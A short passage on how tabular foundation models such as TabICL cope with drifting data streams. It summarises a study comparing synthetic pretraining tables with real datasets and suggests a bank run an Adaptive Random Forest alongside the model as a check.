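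It is hard to tell in advance which streams lie outside the range. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, summarised tables by 21 properties, such as missing values and class balance, and checked whether real datasets resembled the synthetic ones used for pretraining. TabICL's second version, which Verma and colleagues included in their comparison, had the broadest coverage of the four models studied, but its synthetic tables came close to only 57.9% of the classification datasets in one benchmark. Greater similarity was associated with better accuracy mainly because this model ranked first on both, and the association mostly disappeared after adjustment for each model's average similarity. A model will therefore not necessarily fail on a table unlike its pretraining data. The 21 properties also leave out changes over time, so they cannot show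 which kinds of drift a model can handle.

A bank could instead run a simple learner, such as an Adaptive Random Forest, alongside the foundation model and compare their errors as labels arrive. If the forest stayed more accurate long after fresh rows had filled the store, the foundation model's pretraining would probably be a poor match for the new concept.
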